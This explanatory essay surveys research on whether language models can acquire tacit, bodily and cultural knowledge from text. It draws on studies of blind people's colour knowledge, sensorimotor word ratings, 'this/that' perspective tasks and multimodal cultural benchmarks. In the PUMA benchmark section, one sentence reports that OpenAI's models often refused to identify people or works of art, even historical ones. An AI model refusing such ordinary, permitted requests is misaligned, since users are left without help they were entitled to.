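The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have given one of the main replies to the view that people must do a thing to understand it. Their term "interactional expertise" means fluency in a practice gained by talking with the people who do it. Collins has spent 45 years among physicists who detect gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space) without becoming one of them. In a 2006 test, physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with a specialist's, and most could not tell which were his.

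Much of what practitioners know must therefore get into their talk. Someone who had never cooked, but had spent years in kitchens where ceebu jën is made, might discuss the dish well enough to satisfy a cook and would still cook it badly. People can know about a practice without being able to do it, and words can supply much of that knowledge.

Collins learned from conversation, in which he could ask questions and physicists could correct him, so his case doesn't show that he could have learned as much from a library. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that even after 45 years he lacked the general training in physics that the others went through before they specialised. They think this would still show in how he judges new work.

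### Colour without sight

People blind from birth offer another test, because they can't see, touch or hear colour. The philosopher John Locke thought no explanation could make them understand it. Someone who had heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact but think yellow was a texture.

Blind people know much more than that. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes earlier research with Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is like orange and unlike blue or green. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many also associate colours with much the same adjectives as sighted people do, such as red with hot. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard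 Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way everyone learns about quarks or justice, through words.

Kim and colleagues tested what people know about what animals look like, mostly wild ones. In Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019), Bedny says that city dwellers, blind or sighted, don't need to know about lions, but that lions are part of their culture. Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The researchers also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores when people used fewer different words and agreed more on them.

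If blind people learn by remembering descriptions, the groups should agree most about whatever is easiest to describe. Instead, they agreed least about it.

| Property | How easily sighted people described it | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Sighted people sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as white, pink and grey, while the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. The differences between the two groups' answers fit this explanation. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or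 a giraffe differed most in shape from the other two, most blind participants chose the giraffe, while most sighted participants chose the parrot. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted ones to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

Colour doesn't follow from kind in this way, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, but it can follow from an object's purpose. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults how many colours various man-made objects were likely to have, and the two groups largely agreed. Both expected more colours in a book of fairy tales than in an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. Blind people also share the intuition that two stop signs are more likely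 to match in colour than two cars.

Blind and sighted people share far fewer of the facts that have no such reason behind them. Hauptman and colleagues cite research in which all the sighted participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, but only half the blind participants did. Even when blind people know such a fact, they may make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them.

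Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, compared how the brains of blind and sighted people support colour knowledge. According to Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, the study found this knowledge in two regions. One, near the front of the temporal lobe, holds knowledge of objects' colours in both groups. The other depends on having seen colours and holds this knowledge only in sighted people. A sighted person therefore seems to have two records of a strawberry's colour, and a blind person one. Both can answer "red", so a test that collects only answers would miss the difference.

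Language may still contain the facts that blind people miss. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, dispute that sighted people's words help much in learning these colors. But plenty of sentences say that polar bears are white, and Hauptman and colleagues note that a version of GPT-4 trained only on text correctly gives pink as the color of axolotls, a kind of salamander. People have little reason to remember thousands of arbitrary facts, whereas a large model can store them. The same may be true of customs. A stranger could guess why diners at a shared bowl shouldn't let rice fall, but would have to be told about the raised knee. A model that had read the knee rule once or twice might do better than the stranger.

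Blind people are an imperfect comparison for a model with no senses, because they lack only sight and have stroked dogs, heard birds and talked with other people all their lives. Locke himself thought that a blind person could understand a description of a statue's shape, having felt other shapes. Kim and colleagues can't rule out that touch is partly why shape was easier than colour for their blind participants.

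### Bodies, groups and unrecorded conversations

Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge is tacit only because of how people happen to deal with one another. Collins and Thorne give the example of an early gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept one wire short. People did not widely understand until later that the length of the wire mattered, and then a sentence was enough to add what the existing text had left out.

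Somatic knowledge is bodily knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A learner can memorise a physicist's explanation of how a bicycle stays up and still fall off. This kind of knowledge matters less for a chatbot than for a robot, because a chatbot doesn't have to perform physical tasks.

Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living among its members. A cyclist needs it to know what drivers in a particular city expect. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to change with the company and the occasion. A greeting in the wrong setting can seem like a joke or an insult. Most of what makes someone a good guest is collective knowledge, so this kind of knowledge matters most for culture.

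Collins and Thorne argue that language models lack the kind of judgement physicists use to decide which papers to take seriously. Collins once sent several gravitational wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard method of detection. One called it professionally done, but the physicists chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few people kept citing one another, and something about the style seemed off. Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models can't join.

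Collins wrote a short list that covers most of those reasons. It is harder to say how much each should count, because a rule strict enough to exclude every crank might also exclude an unknown Einstein, as one of the physicists mentioned. Collins and Thorne grant that a model might stumble on similar standards from published papers. They also think developers could in principle add recorded speech, though they consider this dangerous without some control over whose speech it is. So they argue that existing text leaves this knowledge out. A transcript of the physicists' conversations would also be text, even if it lost the tone of voice and whatever people were pointing at.

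Collins and Thorne also ran a test in April 2025, based on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant who hopes to win a car picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning the car. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. All ten people whose answers they counted did consider it. But the researchers had just explained the original puzzle to those people, which made the apocalypse stand out as the new part. Novelists have also written a great deal about what survivors need. The models had probably read about it and failed to use it, which is a failure of reasoning and has little to do with unrecorded speech.

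Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail as soon as a question has no written discussion behind it, has not held up. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Fable AI model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. However, Collins and Thorne make an exception for fields with settled rules, and mathematicians can check a counterexample, while there is no comparable way to check a greeting.

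### Tacit knowledge inside a model

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. A system has this kind of knowledge of a rule if it contains no explicit statement of the rule, but one internal mechanism produces all the answers that the rule covers. A system that has memorised each answer separately doesn't qualify.

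Researchers can tell the two apart by altering the mechanism. In 2022 Meng and colleagues changed connections inside an early model, GPT-J, to alter single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The model then usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to generalize or changed unrelated answers. Another team later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is unclear where the model stores the fact.

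Anybody can say where the Eiffel Tower is, so knowing its location isn't tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense. Budding's argument is about how a model stores what it has learned, and a model could store the rule about the raised knee in the same way.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to Polanyi's question by asking whether a model can learn from text what people struggle to state. They collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including which papers a conference accepted and which jokes readers voted for. They then predicted the judgements with two models. One used only scores on criteria that could be put into words or checked by a program, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. The other also learned directly from the texts and their judgements.

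Learning from examples gave better predictions in all seven fields, even mathematics and software. The advantage was largest in peer review and creative writing and tended to be larger where more people took part in judging, which is consistent with Collins's idea of collective knowledge. Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap but do not claim to have shown that it consists of tacit knowledge.

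Text may pass on judgements that nobody has managed to spell out, at least where the practice itself consists of writing. A text corpus can contain thank-you letters as well as advice on writing them, so a model could learn from the letters when gratitude becomes excessive. But the corpus can contain only advice on how to press a mouthful of rice together with the fingers, because the practice itself isn't written.

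## What language models recover about bodily experience from text

Language models have no bodily experience of, for example, pressing rice together with the fingers, but they are trained on a great deal of text by people who do. Researchers test how much a model has learned from this text by asking it about bodily experience and comparing its answers with people's. A good score shows that the model can describe how people experience things, much as a person blind from birth can say that red is like orange.

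### Rating words by sense and body part

The best-known comparison uses two large sets of ratings of English words that psychologists had already collected. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting and easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words on how strongly they experience each one through six senses (the usual five plus sensations inside the body) and through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso.

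In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave almost the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They compared the answers for about 4,442 words that appear in both sets. The models' first answers were that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how strongly human beings experience each word.

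The models agreed with people most on non-sensorimotor qualities, less on the senses and least on movement. For pleasantness, a non-sensorimotor quality, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93, where 1 would mean the same ordering of words and 0 no relation. A second test compared each model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with one another. The table counts the cases, across all four models, in which there was no evidence that the model did worse.

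| Kind of feature | Cases in which the model did as well as another person |
|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six of the sensory and motor cases.

The decline is less regular than this suggests, because all four models did poorly on movement but only some did poorly on the senses. Xu and colleagues also combined all the ratings of each kind and measured how well models and people agreed on which words are alike. The OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor qualities, but about 0.2 lower on movement. The Google models scored more than 0.2 lower on both, with no significant difference between the senses and movement. GPT-4 also agreed with people more on touch (0.76) than on how exciting a word is (0.64).

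Language models may have trouble with movement because people seldom write about it. For example, a novelist may write that a character picked up a cup without mentioning the hand. Xu and colleagues suggest this explanation and a second one, that knowledge of movement may depend more on actually moving. Their data aren't enough to tell which is right. Some of the human ratings are also hard to interpret, because it isn't clear how anyone should answer when asked how strongly they experience "justice" with their torso.

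### Whether training on pictures helps

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues therefore asked whether the newer models had improved most on features related to sight. They used people's ratings to measure how strongly each of the 18 features is related to vision. Ease of imagining is strongly related to it, and taste hardly at all. GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on features with a stronger relation to vision, and the strength of that relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

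The comparison doesn't separate the effect of vision from the effects of size and release date. GPT-4 is newer than GPT-3.5 and differs from it in much more than its use of images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model for outsiders to adjust for this. Xu and colleagues call the analysis a pilot. Size alone can greatly improve sensory ratings, which weakens the argument that vision must explain GPT-4's gains because they were mainly on features linked to sight. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports that Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 on sensory ratings in its small version and 0.73 in a version about nine times larger. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, another text model, did about as well as GPT-4.

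A fairer test compares a text model with a vision-language model built on top of it. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison using 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Across four pairs of models, the version trained on pictures scored 2.32 percentage points higher on average. A second task tested whether a model's internal representation of a word like "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". Training on pictures brought no clear gain on this task, and BERT, a text model from 2018, had the highest score, 72%.

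Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 92% of the questions on sound, touch, taste and smell, compared with 88% for a group of graduate students, but only 60% of the visual questions, compared with 85% for the students. Many of the visual questions were spatial puzzles, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. A model can fail such a puzzle even if it has learned what a 7 looks like.

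The ratings in *The Grounding Gap* include something close to another matched pair. Alibaba's text model Qwen3 8B reached 0.81 on sensory ratings, while the vision-language model of the same name and size reached 0.30. Its developers may have changed other things too, so the lower score doesn't prove that adding pictures does harm. But together the two studies provide little evidence that adding pictures to a finished text model teaches it much about the senses. Yang and colleagues suspect that captioned photographs mostly convey surface appearance. Models trained on text and pictures together from the start might gain more, but they have no text-only version for comparison.

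### How much is in the text

Researchers had found that text carries information about sensory experience before chatbots became popular. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes two studies from 2021. Abdou and colleagues compared a language model's representations of colours with a standard map of how people perceive colour. Ilharco and colleagues matched BERT's representations of concrete words with representations from a program trained on images. The language models had learned from text alone something about how colours and objects resemble one another.

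In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's models written descriptions of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other stimuli, and asked how similar each pair was. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six modalities and reproduced the colour wheel, on which violet sits beside red. GPT-4 also reproduced differences between how English and Russian speakers name colours. These are real differences between groups, but probably among the easiest for a language model to learn, because the Russian division between light and dark blue, for instance, appears in the text itself.

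The strongest evidence that language models can recover information about bodily experience from text comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. Their main model, Llama 3 70B, had been trained only to predict text, not to act as a chatbot. They gave it a few definitions with the matching words, followed by a new definition, and took the internal representation from which it produced the next word. They used these representations to predict how people rate things on scales such as the speed or size of animals. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 for 48 of 52 scales, and the median correlation was 0.82. The representations also helped to predict activity in visual areas of the brain while people looked at photographs.

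This result and the rating study's appear to conflict because the two studies tested different things. People often write about how fast cheetahs are, but rarely about how much they experience cheetahs with their feet. The two studies' findings on where text falls short also partly overlap. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues had the model choose the odd one out of three objects, it matched people's choices 52% of the time, against a ceiling of 68% set by how often people agree with each other. It matched them least well when they had relied on colour or texture. Colour is also the biggest gap in blind people's knowledge of animals.

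Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, measured how much of each sense a program can recover from Mandarin text. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record which words occur near each other. They trained a simple program on the vectors and human ratings for nine-tenths of the words, then used it to predict the ratings for the rest. Across 11 senses and body parts, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.78 for sight to 0.39 for taste. For "breakfast", people rated taste 4.5 out of 5, and the program predicted 3.0. Taste is hard to predict partly because most words have no taste, which leaves few examples to learn from.

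### Having knowledge and drawing on it

A person who knows a lot about smell may still describe a market without mentioning how it smells. Chlapanis and colleagues tested models for this difference between knowing and mentioning, using two kinds of task. In the first, models give a rating on a named quality, as in the studies above. In the second, they are given a word and list whatever comes to mind. A person given "art" might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert.

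For the listing task, the researchers took 293 abstract nouns from an earlier experiment with people and asked each of 21 models for four answers per noun, ten times over. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. (Sorting by hand gave almost the same results.) They calculated the share of each noun's answers in each category, then measured whether the nouns that bring feelings to mind for people also do so for each model. They did the same for the other three categories. For the rating task, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 qualities.

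The table shows the average correlations with people for five of the models, with the sensory and motor parts of the rating task separately.

| Model | Listing | Rating, all qualities | Rating, senses | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 | 0.729 | 0.495 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 | 0.846 | 0.432 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 | 0.839 | 0.583 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.393 |
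| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 | 0.883 | 0.119 |

Llama scored 0.37 on the listing task, the highest of any model, whereas two separate groups of people would agree at about 0.97. On the rating task, the best model reached 0.76. The main text gives the ceiling for that task as 0.89, but the appendix gives it as about 0.78, which would put the best models close to it. With either ceiling, models do far better when they are given a quality to rate than when they have to list the qualities themselves.

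By these figures, the sensory gap of 2023 has largely closed for large models, at least for ratings. The gap in movement hasn't, although this study measured movement with only one question, about self-motion.

The models listed more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, which were their main omission. They mentioned the senses about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better. The models' lists resembled one another much more than they resembled people's, so the gap probably comes from something common to the way companies train them.

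The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The ceiling compares averages over whole groups, and one person's four answers would also fall well short of it. The people in the first experiment were also German speakers, while the models answered English translations, so some of the gap could be a difference between languages. That is unlikely to be the main cause, because the best model did no better in a second experiment on 236 abstract words from an English-language study (0.36, against 0.91 for people). With concrete words, the models reached between 0.29 and 0.53.

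The models do seem to contain this information. Chlapanis and colleagues split the activity of two small Google models into separate features and found some that correlated with people's ratings, mostly at 0.6 to 0.8. When they held a "social" feature at a high level, the share of social answers in the lists rose by 14.7 percentage points.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on human ratings of about 2,400 English words for 11 senses and body parts. Before this training, the model's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, which is no better than guessing. Afterwards, its ratings of words outside that set had correlations above 0.8 with people's for seven of the 11 senses and body parts. The model probably already had most of the information and learned how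 to report it, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it what thousands of other things look or feel like. Training on questions and answers about the senses barely improved the ratings, so learning to use such knowledge in one task may not help a model use it in another.

Training on pictures may sometimes work in the same way. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared matched pairs of text-only and vision-language models on taxonomic knowledge, such as that a trout is a fish. The vision-language models often did better on text-only questions, but closer tests found no significant difference in the taxonomic knowledge of the two kinds of model.

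The European American fish experts in Wisconsin also knew more than they said when hurried, and the researchers attributed this to how people organise their knowledge. By that standard, a model that can rate the smell of any food but doesn't mention smell when describing a meal has learned only part of what a cook knows. People who ask a chatbot to plan a dinner don't usually ask it for such ratings first. The newest models in the table date from early 2026. Companies have released stronger ones since, so the figures may have changed, although larger models had not done better on the listing task up to then.

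### Whose experience the ratings record

A high score in these studies means that a model's ratings agree with those of particular people. The Glasgow raters all belonged to the university's community, and their average age was under 22. The Lancaster raters were experienced users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both groups rated English words.

If a model gives "rice" a low score for touch, someone in Glasgow who eats it with a fork would probably agree. A Senegalese diner who has eaten ceebu jën by hand since childhood might not, but the data doesn't include such diners, so a model that gave their answer would score worse. Agreement with these norms can show that a model has learned what some English speakers report about their bodies, but it isn't evidence of cultural breadth. Xu and colleagues list the restriction to English among the limits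 of their study.

Ratings in other languages exist, but few researchers have used them to look for differences between languages. Chen and colleagues had 291 Mandarin speakers rate words on the senses and body parts. Sight got the highest average rating for 47% of the words, and sensations inside the body for 39%. The high share for inner sensation may reflect the word list rather than Chinese culture, because the list contains many abstract nouns, adjectives and adverbs, which tend to score high on inner sensation. Distinguishing these explanations would require English speakers' ratings of matching words.

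Wu and colleagues found that training the model on Dutch people's ratings raised its agreement with English speakers about which words are alike from 0.19 to 0.58, and training on English ratings raised agreement with Dutch speakers from 0.13 to 0.64. This helps anyone who can't afford to collect ratings in every language, and it suggests that Dutch and English speakers have much the same idea of what shouting or bread is like. It also means that a model can improve on both sets of ratings without learning anything about where the two groups differ. Training in the same language as the test worked better, with agreement of about 0.72 in each case. Some of that advantage could reflect real differences between the groups, but on the English test some of it certainly arose because the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, while the test included movement.

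### "This" and "that" across a table

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) is the only one of these studies that tests bodily knowledge and differences between groups together. It uses the words "this" and "that", and their Chinese counterparts *zhè* and *nà*, because their use depends on where people's bodies are and differs between groups.

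In one scene, two women, Ava and Irie, stand at opposite ends of a long table, and the reader is told to be Ava. There are three plates of fruit, one near Ava, one near Irie and one in the middle. Ava says, "Eat that plate of fruit", somebody does, and the reader is asked which fruit is left. If "that" means the plate far from Ava, Irie's plate is gone, and the plates near Ava and in the middle remain. If Ava says "this" instead, the plate near her is gone. When Irie speaks, the reader has to imagine standing where she stands, because "this" now means the plate near Irie and "that" means the one near Ava.

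320 people, half native speakers of English and half of Chinese, gave 6,400 answers about five scenes of this kind. Most participants saw sentences that also contained words such as "my" and "your". The main comparison uses the 40 English speakers and 40 Chinese speakers who saw only "this" and "that". Five models answered the same questions ten times each in both languages. The table shows the percentage of answers that fit the speaker's position, with English before the slash and Chinese after it.

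| Sentence | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You say "this" | 76.5 / 84.5 | 72 / 80 | 48 / 0 | 62 / 48 | 22 / 4 | 20 / 12 |
| You say "that" | 81.5 / 52 | 30 / 24 | 34 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| The other person says "this" | 62.5 / 86 | 60 / 70 | 48 / 0 | 36 / 36 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| The other person says "that" | 64 / 53 | 30 / 48 | 24 / 0 | 16 / 10 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

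English speakers treated "this" and "that" as clear opposites, but about a third of them kept answering from their own end of the table when the other person spoke. For Chinese speakers, it made almost no difference who was speaking, but they split nearly evenly over which plate *nà* referred to.

Wang and colleagues connect this with an old theory that English speakers prefer to be explicit and Chinese speakers leave more to context. Their example is that an English recipe lists 200 grams of sugar where a Chinese one often lists "a suitable amount". The experiment doesn't test that theory. *Nà* may be less tied to distance than "that", in which case the result would reflect the word's meaning rather than how people see a table. The study also uses language as a proxy for culture, although English speakers could come from almost anywhere.

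None of the five models reproduced either pattern. A common answer, which people almost never gave, was that all three plates were left. Qwen3 Max chose it 54% to 84% of the time. Misunderstanding "that" can't explain this answer, since one plate must be gone whichever plate the word refers to. The instructions didn't say how many options to pick, which may have misled some models. But this can't fully explain the results, because some models did well in the same format once the sentence also said whose plate it was. In Chinese, GPT-5.1 went from 24% to 86% when "that" became "that one of yours". Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them an example first, made little difference.

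The paper concludes that the models show no cultural differences and reason in an English way whatever the language. Its figures fit this for Gemini, whose answers hardly changed between languages, but fit less well for Claude. When the other person said "this" in Chinese, Claude answered 60% of the time that only that person's plate was left, as if Claude had been the speaker. Fewer than one in ten Chinese speakers read the sentence that way. So Claude did answer differently in Chinese, but it was worst at what Chinese speakers did best. GPT-5.1 came closest to people. It did slightly better on "this" in Chinese than in English, as they did, although each of its percentages comes from only 50 answers.

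Text may be a poor source for learning words like "this" and "that", because people talking in person usually point, and writers seldom record the gesture or where everyone is standing. Pictures can supply some of this context, but earlier vision-language models had trouble with these words even when given pictures. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), GPT-4o chose the right sentence for a picture more than 99% of the time when the choice depended on ordinary vocabulary, but about half the time when it depended on words like "this" and "that".

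## Benchmarks that use pictures, sound and video

Researchers build multimodal cultural benchmarks to test whether a model would recognise a dish or a greeting if it saw one, which text-only questions can't show. Most items pair a photograph, recording or film with a question about it.

The first benchmarks used still photographs. MaRVL appeared in 2021, CVQA and CulturalVQA in 2024, and WorldCuisines, which covers food, in 2025. CulturalVQA has questions about food, clothing and rituals in 11 countries, according to *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). CVQA covers more than two dozen countries and about as many languages, and sorts its pictures into ten categories. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) points out that CVQA took these categories, with small changes, from an older test of general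 knowledge about pictures that had nothing to do with culture.

### How builders make and score a question

Benchmark builders usually look for material online, which limits what they can find. Pawar and colleagues note that people tend to upload attractive photographs, so pictures of everyday objects are scarce, and that some cultures have a much smaller presence on the internet than others.

*MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how its benchmark was built. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, covers 18 combinations of language and country. About five local experts worked on each, some as curators who wrote the questions and others as auditors who checked them. The auditors first divided six broad subjects (sports, cuisine, festivals, tourism, rituals and education) into local topics, such as particular regional festivals in Japan. The team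 then searched YouTube for videos on these topics. Auditors kept a video only if it was mainly in the local language, showed authentic cultural scenes, lasted more than a minute and could support at least four or five difficult questions.

Curators wrote each question in the local language, with its answer and the steps that lead to it. They practised on a tenth of the data first. The researchers told them which questions would be too easy for a model, for example because a single frame, the soundtrack alone or general knowledge would be enough to answer them. Auditors answered the practice questions without seeing the curators' answers. When an auditor and a curator disagreed, they revised the question until they agreed, or discarded it. Auditors answered half of all the questions in the project this way.

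To measure human performance, the team recruited new people from each place, who watched the videos and could search the web but not use a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared every answer, human or machine, with the curator's and scored it 0, 1 or 2. The risk of bias from having a Google model score other Google models is small, because most answers are short facts, such as a number or the name of an object.

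*PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) scores answers without a judge. For most of its questions about Poland, a program reduces each word of the answer to its dictionary form, then checks for required and forbidden words. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it rules out questions with many different good answers. The team also ran several leading models on the draft questions and read the answers to find faults in the questions. They replaced 28 questions and substantially rewrote 57.

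Both teams needed questions with one agreed answer, so the customs that people in a place disagree about are the least likely to appear in the tests.

### Four fish or three

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tests models on social norms with pairs of pictures. In one pair, a guest at a celebration in Japan gives a ceramic plate with koi on it, four in one picture and three in the other. The model sees one picture at a time, with the name of the country, and must classify the behaviour as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral.

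The plate with four fish is inappropriate because *shi*, a Japanese word for four, sounds like the word for death. The plate with three is neutral. The model gets credit only if it classifies both pictures correctly, so it has to count the fish, see that the plate is a gift and know that the number matters. A model that had learned only that plates make good presents in Japan would give both pictures the same label and get no credit. Random guessing would get one pair in nine right.

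NormViz takes its norms from three earlier text benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how clearly a picture could show each norm, and the researchers dropped those that scored below seven. They dropped a custom in which the bride's family gives a Japanese tea set, for example, because a picture can't easily show whose family is giving it. Image generators then produced most of the pictures, and three people from the relevant country labelled each pair of pictures. The researchers kept a pair if the pictures matched their descriptions and a majority agreed on the labels, which left fewer than four in ten of the 8,456 candidate pairs.

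The rule about the fish began as a sentence, and a model that had read the sentence and could count would pass. The item is a fair test of whether a model can connect a written rule with something it sees. BLEnD-Vis and ValueGround measure this more directly by posing the same question in words and in pictures. But nobody could learn the rule from the picture, just as Geertz could not have learned from a film of an eyelid that a boy was winking.

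### Scores in 2026

*VULCA-BENCH* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the fourth benchmark, requires models to write art criticism. All four date from 2026. The table gives the best result for a model without special training on the task.

| Benchmark | Size | Groups | Human score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA-Cultural | 2,400 questions on 540 videos | 18 combinations of language and country | 95.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.1% |
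| PUMA | 900 tasks with images, audio or documents | Poland | None with the main results | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 79.7% |
| VULCA-Bench | 7,410 artworks with expert critiques | Eight art traditions | None with the main results | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% of expected points covered |
| NormViz | 3,272 pairs of pictures | 16 countries | None with the main results | Gemini 3 Flash, 25.3% of pairs |

The videos in MINERVA-Cultural average nearly 13 minutes, and a typical question requires five pieces of evidence. People outscored the best model by 50 percentage points. Part of that gap exists because the team trained the curators to write questions that models would get wrong.

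The differences between places are harder to dismiss. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64% on the Korean questions. On the five sets from India, out of 18 in total, it scored 48% in English, 42% in Hindi, 39% in Marathi, 32% in Tamil and 28% in Telugu, while people scored between 93% and 98% on all five. A single average for India would have hidden most of this variation. The sets contain different questions, so some of the spread may come from the videos rather than from what the model knows about each group.

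Adding the soundtrack to the pictures raised Gemini's score by 4.3 points on average and by 8.2 points for Taiwan. The sound therefore contains information that the pictures lack, but Gemini didn't need the sound for most of the questions it answered correctly.

Singh and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with the curators' steps on questions the models got completely wrong. They attribute about three-quarters of the failures to what they call cultural visual perception, which includes focusing on the wrong moment or object. They acknowledge that some of these may be ordinary failures of perception. For example, a model may miss the exchange of rings in a wedding video because it searched the wrong ten minutes, even if its training covered weddings well.

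On PUMA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 82% and 85% in the three picture categories, which cover history and culture, contemporary life, and geography. It reached 91% on questions about recorded speech but only 56% on music and other sounds, where no model did better. That category includes instruments, animals, jingles and machinery, all with some connection to Poland. Dadas and colleagues suggest that developers give such sounds low priority because they have fewer practical uses.

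Some of the other low scores on PUMA have little to do with knowledge, because OpenAI's models often refused to identify people or works of art, even historical ones. A third of the tasks consist of transcribing speech, copying text from scans or extracting data from documents, so the overall score of 79.7% doesn't measure only cultural knowledge. Claude Fable 5 scored 85% on geography but only 62% on contemporary life, and has no overall score because it doesn't accept audio.

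VULCA-Bench divides art criticism into five layers: what is visible, technique, symbols, history and philosophy. A model shown a Chinese ink painting of plum blossom might name the flower and the technique but miss that plum blossom stands for resilience. For each artistic tradition, specialists listed 25 to 30 points that a critique might cover. A program then searches the model's critique for words associated with each point. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89% of the points in the first two layers and 58% in the other three, and coverage by the other four models fell by similar or larger amounts.

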